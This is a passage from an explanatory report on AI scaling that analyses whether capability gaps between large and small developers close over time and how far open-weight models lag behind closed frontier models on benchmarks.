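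A year later, all three and two colleagues qualified this conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the share of tasks a model completes. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which hardly any useful measure does. If two developers' compute grows as aᵗ and bᵗ, the difference between their values of log log C settles at a constant, log(log b/log a), so the gap lasts or widens on any measure that grows faster than log log C.

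One measure with no upper limit is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's estimate that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. With their growth rates, a model with ten times the effective compute has a time horizon about three times as long.

Consider a larger developer with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute and a smaller one with 10²⁴. Better hardware and methods multiply both figures by 3.8 a year, and the larger developer also triples its spending every year. Suppose its model has a time horizon of 8 hours today, so that the smaller developer's has 2.6. The two papers' formulas then give:

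| | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of effective compute | 10 | 2,400 | 590,000 |
| Difference in loss | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Success on one-hour tasks, larger developer | 86% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, smaller developer | 70% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Time horizon, larger developer | 8 hours | 3,000 hours | 1.2 million hours |
| Time horizon, smaller developer | 2.6 hours | 68 hours | 1,800 hours |

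These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows whether such trends can last ten years. The loss difference widens to about 0.068 before shrinking. The success rates nearly converge while the time horizons move far apart, even though both rows come from the same pair of models. If the smaller developer's spending grew as fast as the larger one's, the loss difference would shrink from the start, and the ratio of time horizons would stay at about three.

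A small difference in success rates can still matter. After five years, the smaller developer's model fails 2.6% of one-hour tasks and the larger developer's fails 0.1%. Someone who checks every result may hardly notice, but someone who runs a million tasks unchecked gets 26,000 failures instead of 1,000. In chess, by contrast, engines keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a person who wants a strong opponent gains nothing from a better engine.

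The convergence argument also assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models skills that ordinary text doesn't contain. In their data, the gap to the best model on MMLU-Pro narrowed among models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, but stayed constant or widened among models of a fixed size. Fogelson and colleagues say the shared gains that drive convergence could come much more slowly if leaders keep their improvements secret.

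### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

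Other tests give longer lags:

| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government cybersecurity tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

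Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October cybersecurity figure. It also reports that the average general lag was three months a year earlier. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 benchmarks and measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. The longer lag on tests with unpublished questions suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests. Faults in the services that run these models may also lower their scores on private tests.

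Sources disagree on whether open models are falling further behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds a shorter lag in cybersecurity than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

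These lags reflect more than efficiency. Amazon and Alibaba are among the largest companies in the world, and OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models. The lag therefore depends partly on which companies publish their weights. It would grow if Moonshot stopped publishing its own, even if its methods stayed the same. Closed developers may also have better unreleased models, and followers' scores depend partly on what they learned from those developers' earlier models.

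Z.ai is a better test of efficiency because its compute is known to be small. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-5 reached eight months earlier. At the growth rates in the worked example, a leader's effective compute grows about fivefold in eight months, so Z.ai would have narrowed a gap of more than tenfold in spending to about fivefold in results. But if better methods bring a tenfold gain each year, as Epoch AI guesses, effective compute grows about twelvefold in eight months, and Z.ai may have closed little or none of the gap. The score's margin of error also covers several months of progress. This rough check fits Epoch AI's view that efficiency narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

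### Leading, following and serving one task

To build the best model in the world, a developer needs compute on the scale of the frontier developers. Even on measures where the gap shrinks towards zero, the developer with more effective compute stays slightly ahead, which is enough to win a contract that goes to the top scorer. A smaller developer could take the lead with a breakthrough, but it would have to keep the method secret long enough to benefit. Frontier developers can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

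A smaller developer can stay within a few months of the leaders with much less compute, but it isn't cheap. Arcee spent $20 million on a set of models that included Trinity Large, and the result was still well behind the best open-weight models. A follower also has to keep raising its spending to keep up. In the worked example, the smaller developer's time horizon is 11 months behind today. If its budget stays flat, the gap grows to more than three years after five years, although its success rate on one-hour tasks almost catches up. Followers also depend on others for papers, open-weight models and teacher models, and would fall further behind if these became harder to get.

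A team that serves one task can ignore most of this gap, because the performance it needs stays fixed. In the worked example, if a customer needs a model that completes 95% of one-hour tasks of a certain kind, the larger developer gets there in about 13 months and the smaller one, on a constant budget, in just under four years. After that, the customer has little reason to pay for the stronger model. A real team can usually move faster by fine-tuning an open-weight model on that task alone. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. A suitable starting model may therefore soon be available even for a task that only the best closed models can do today.
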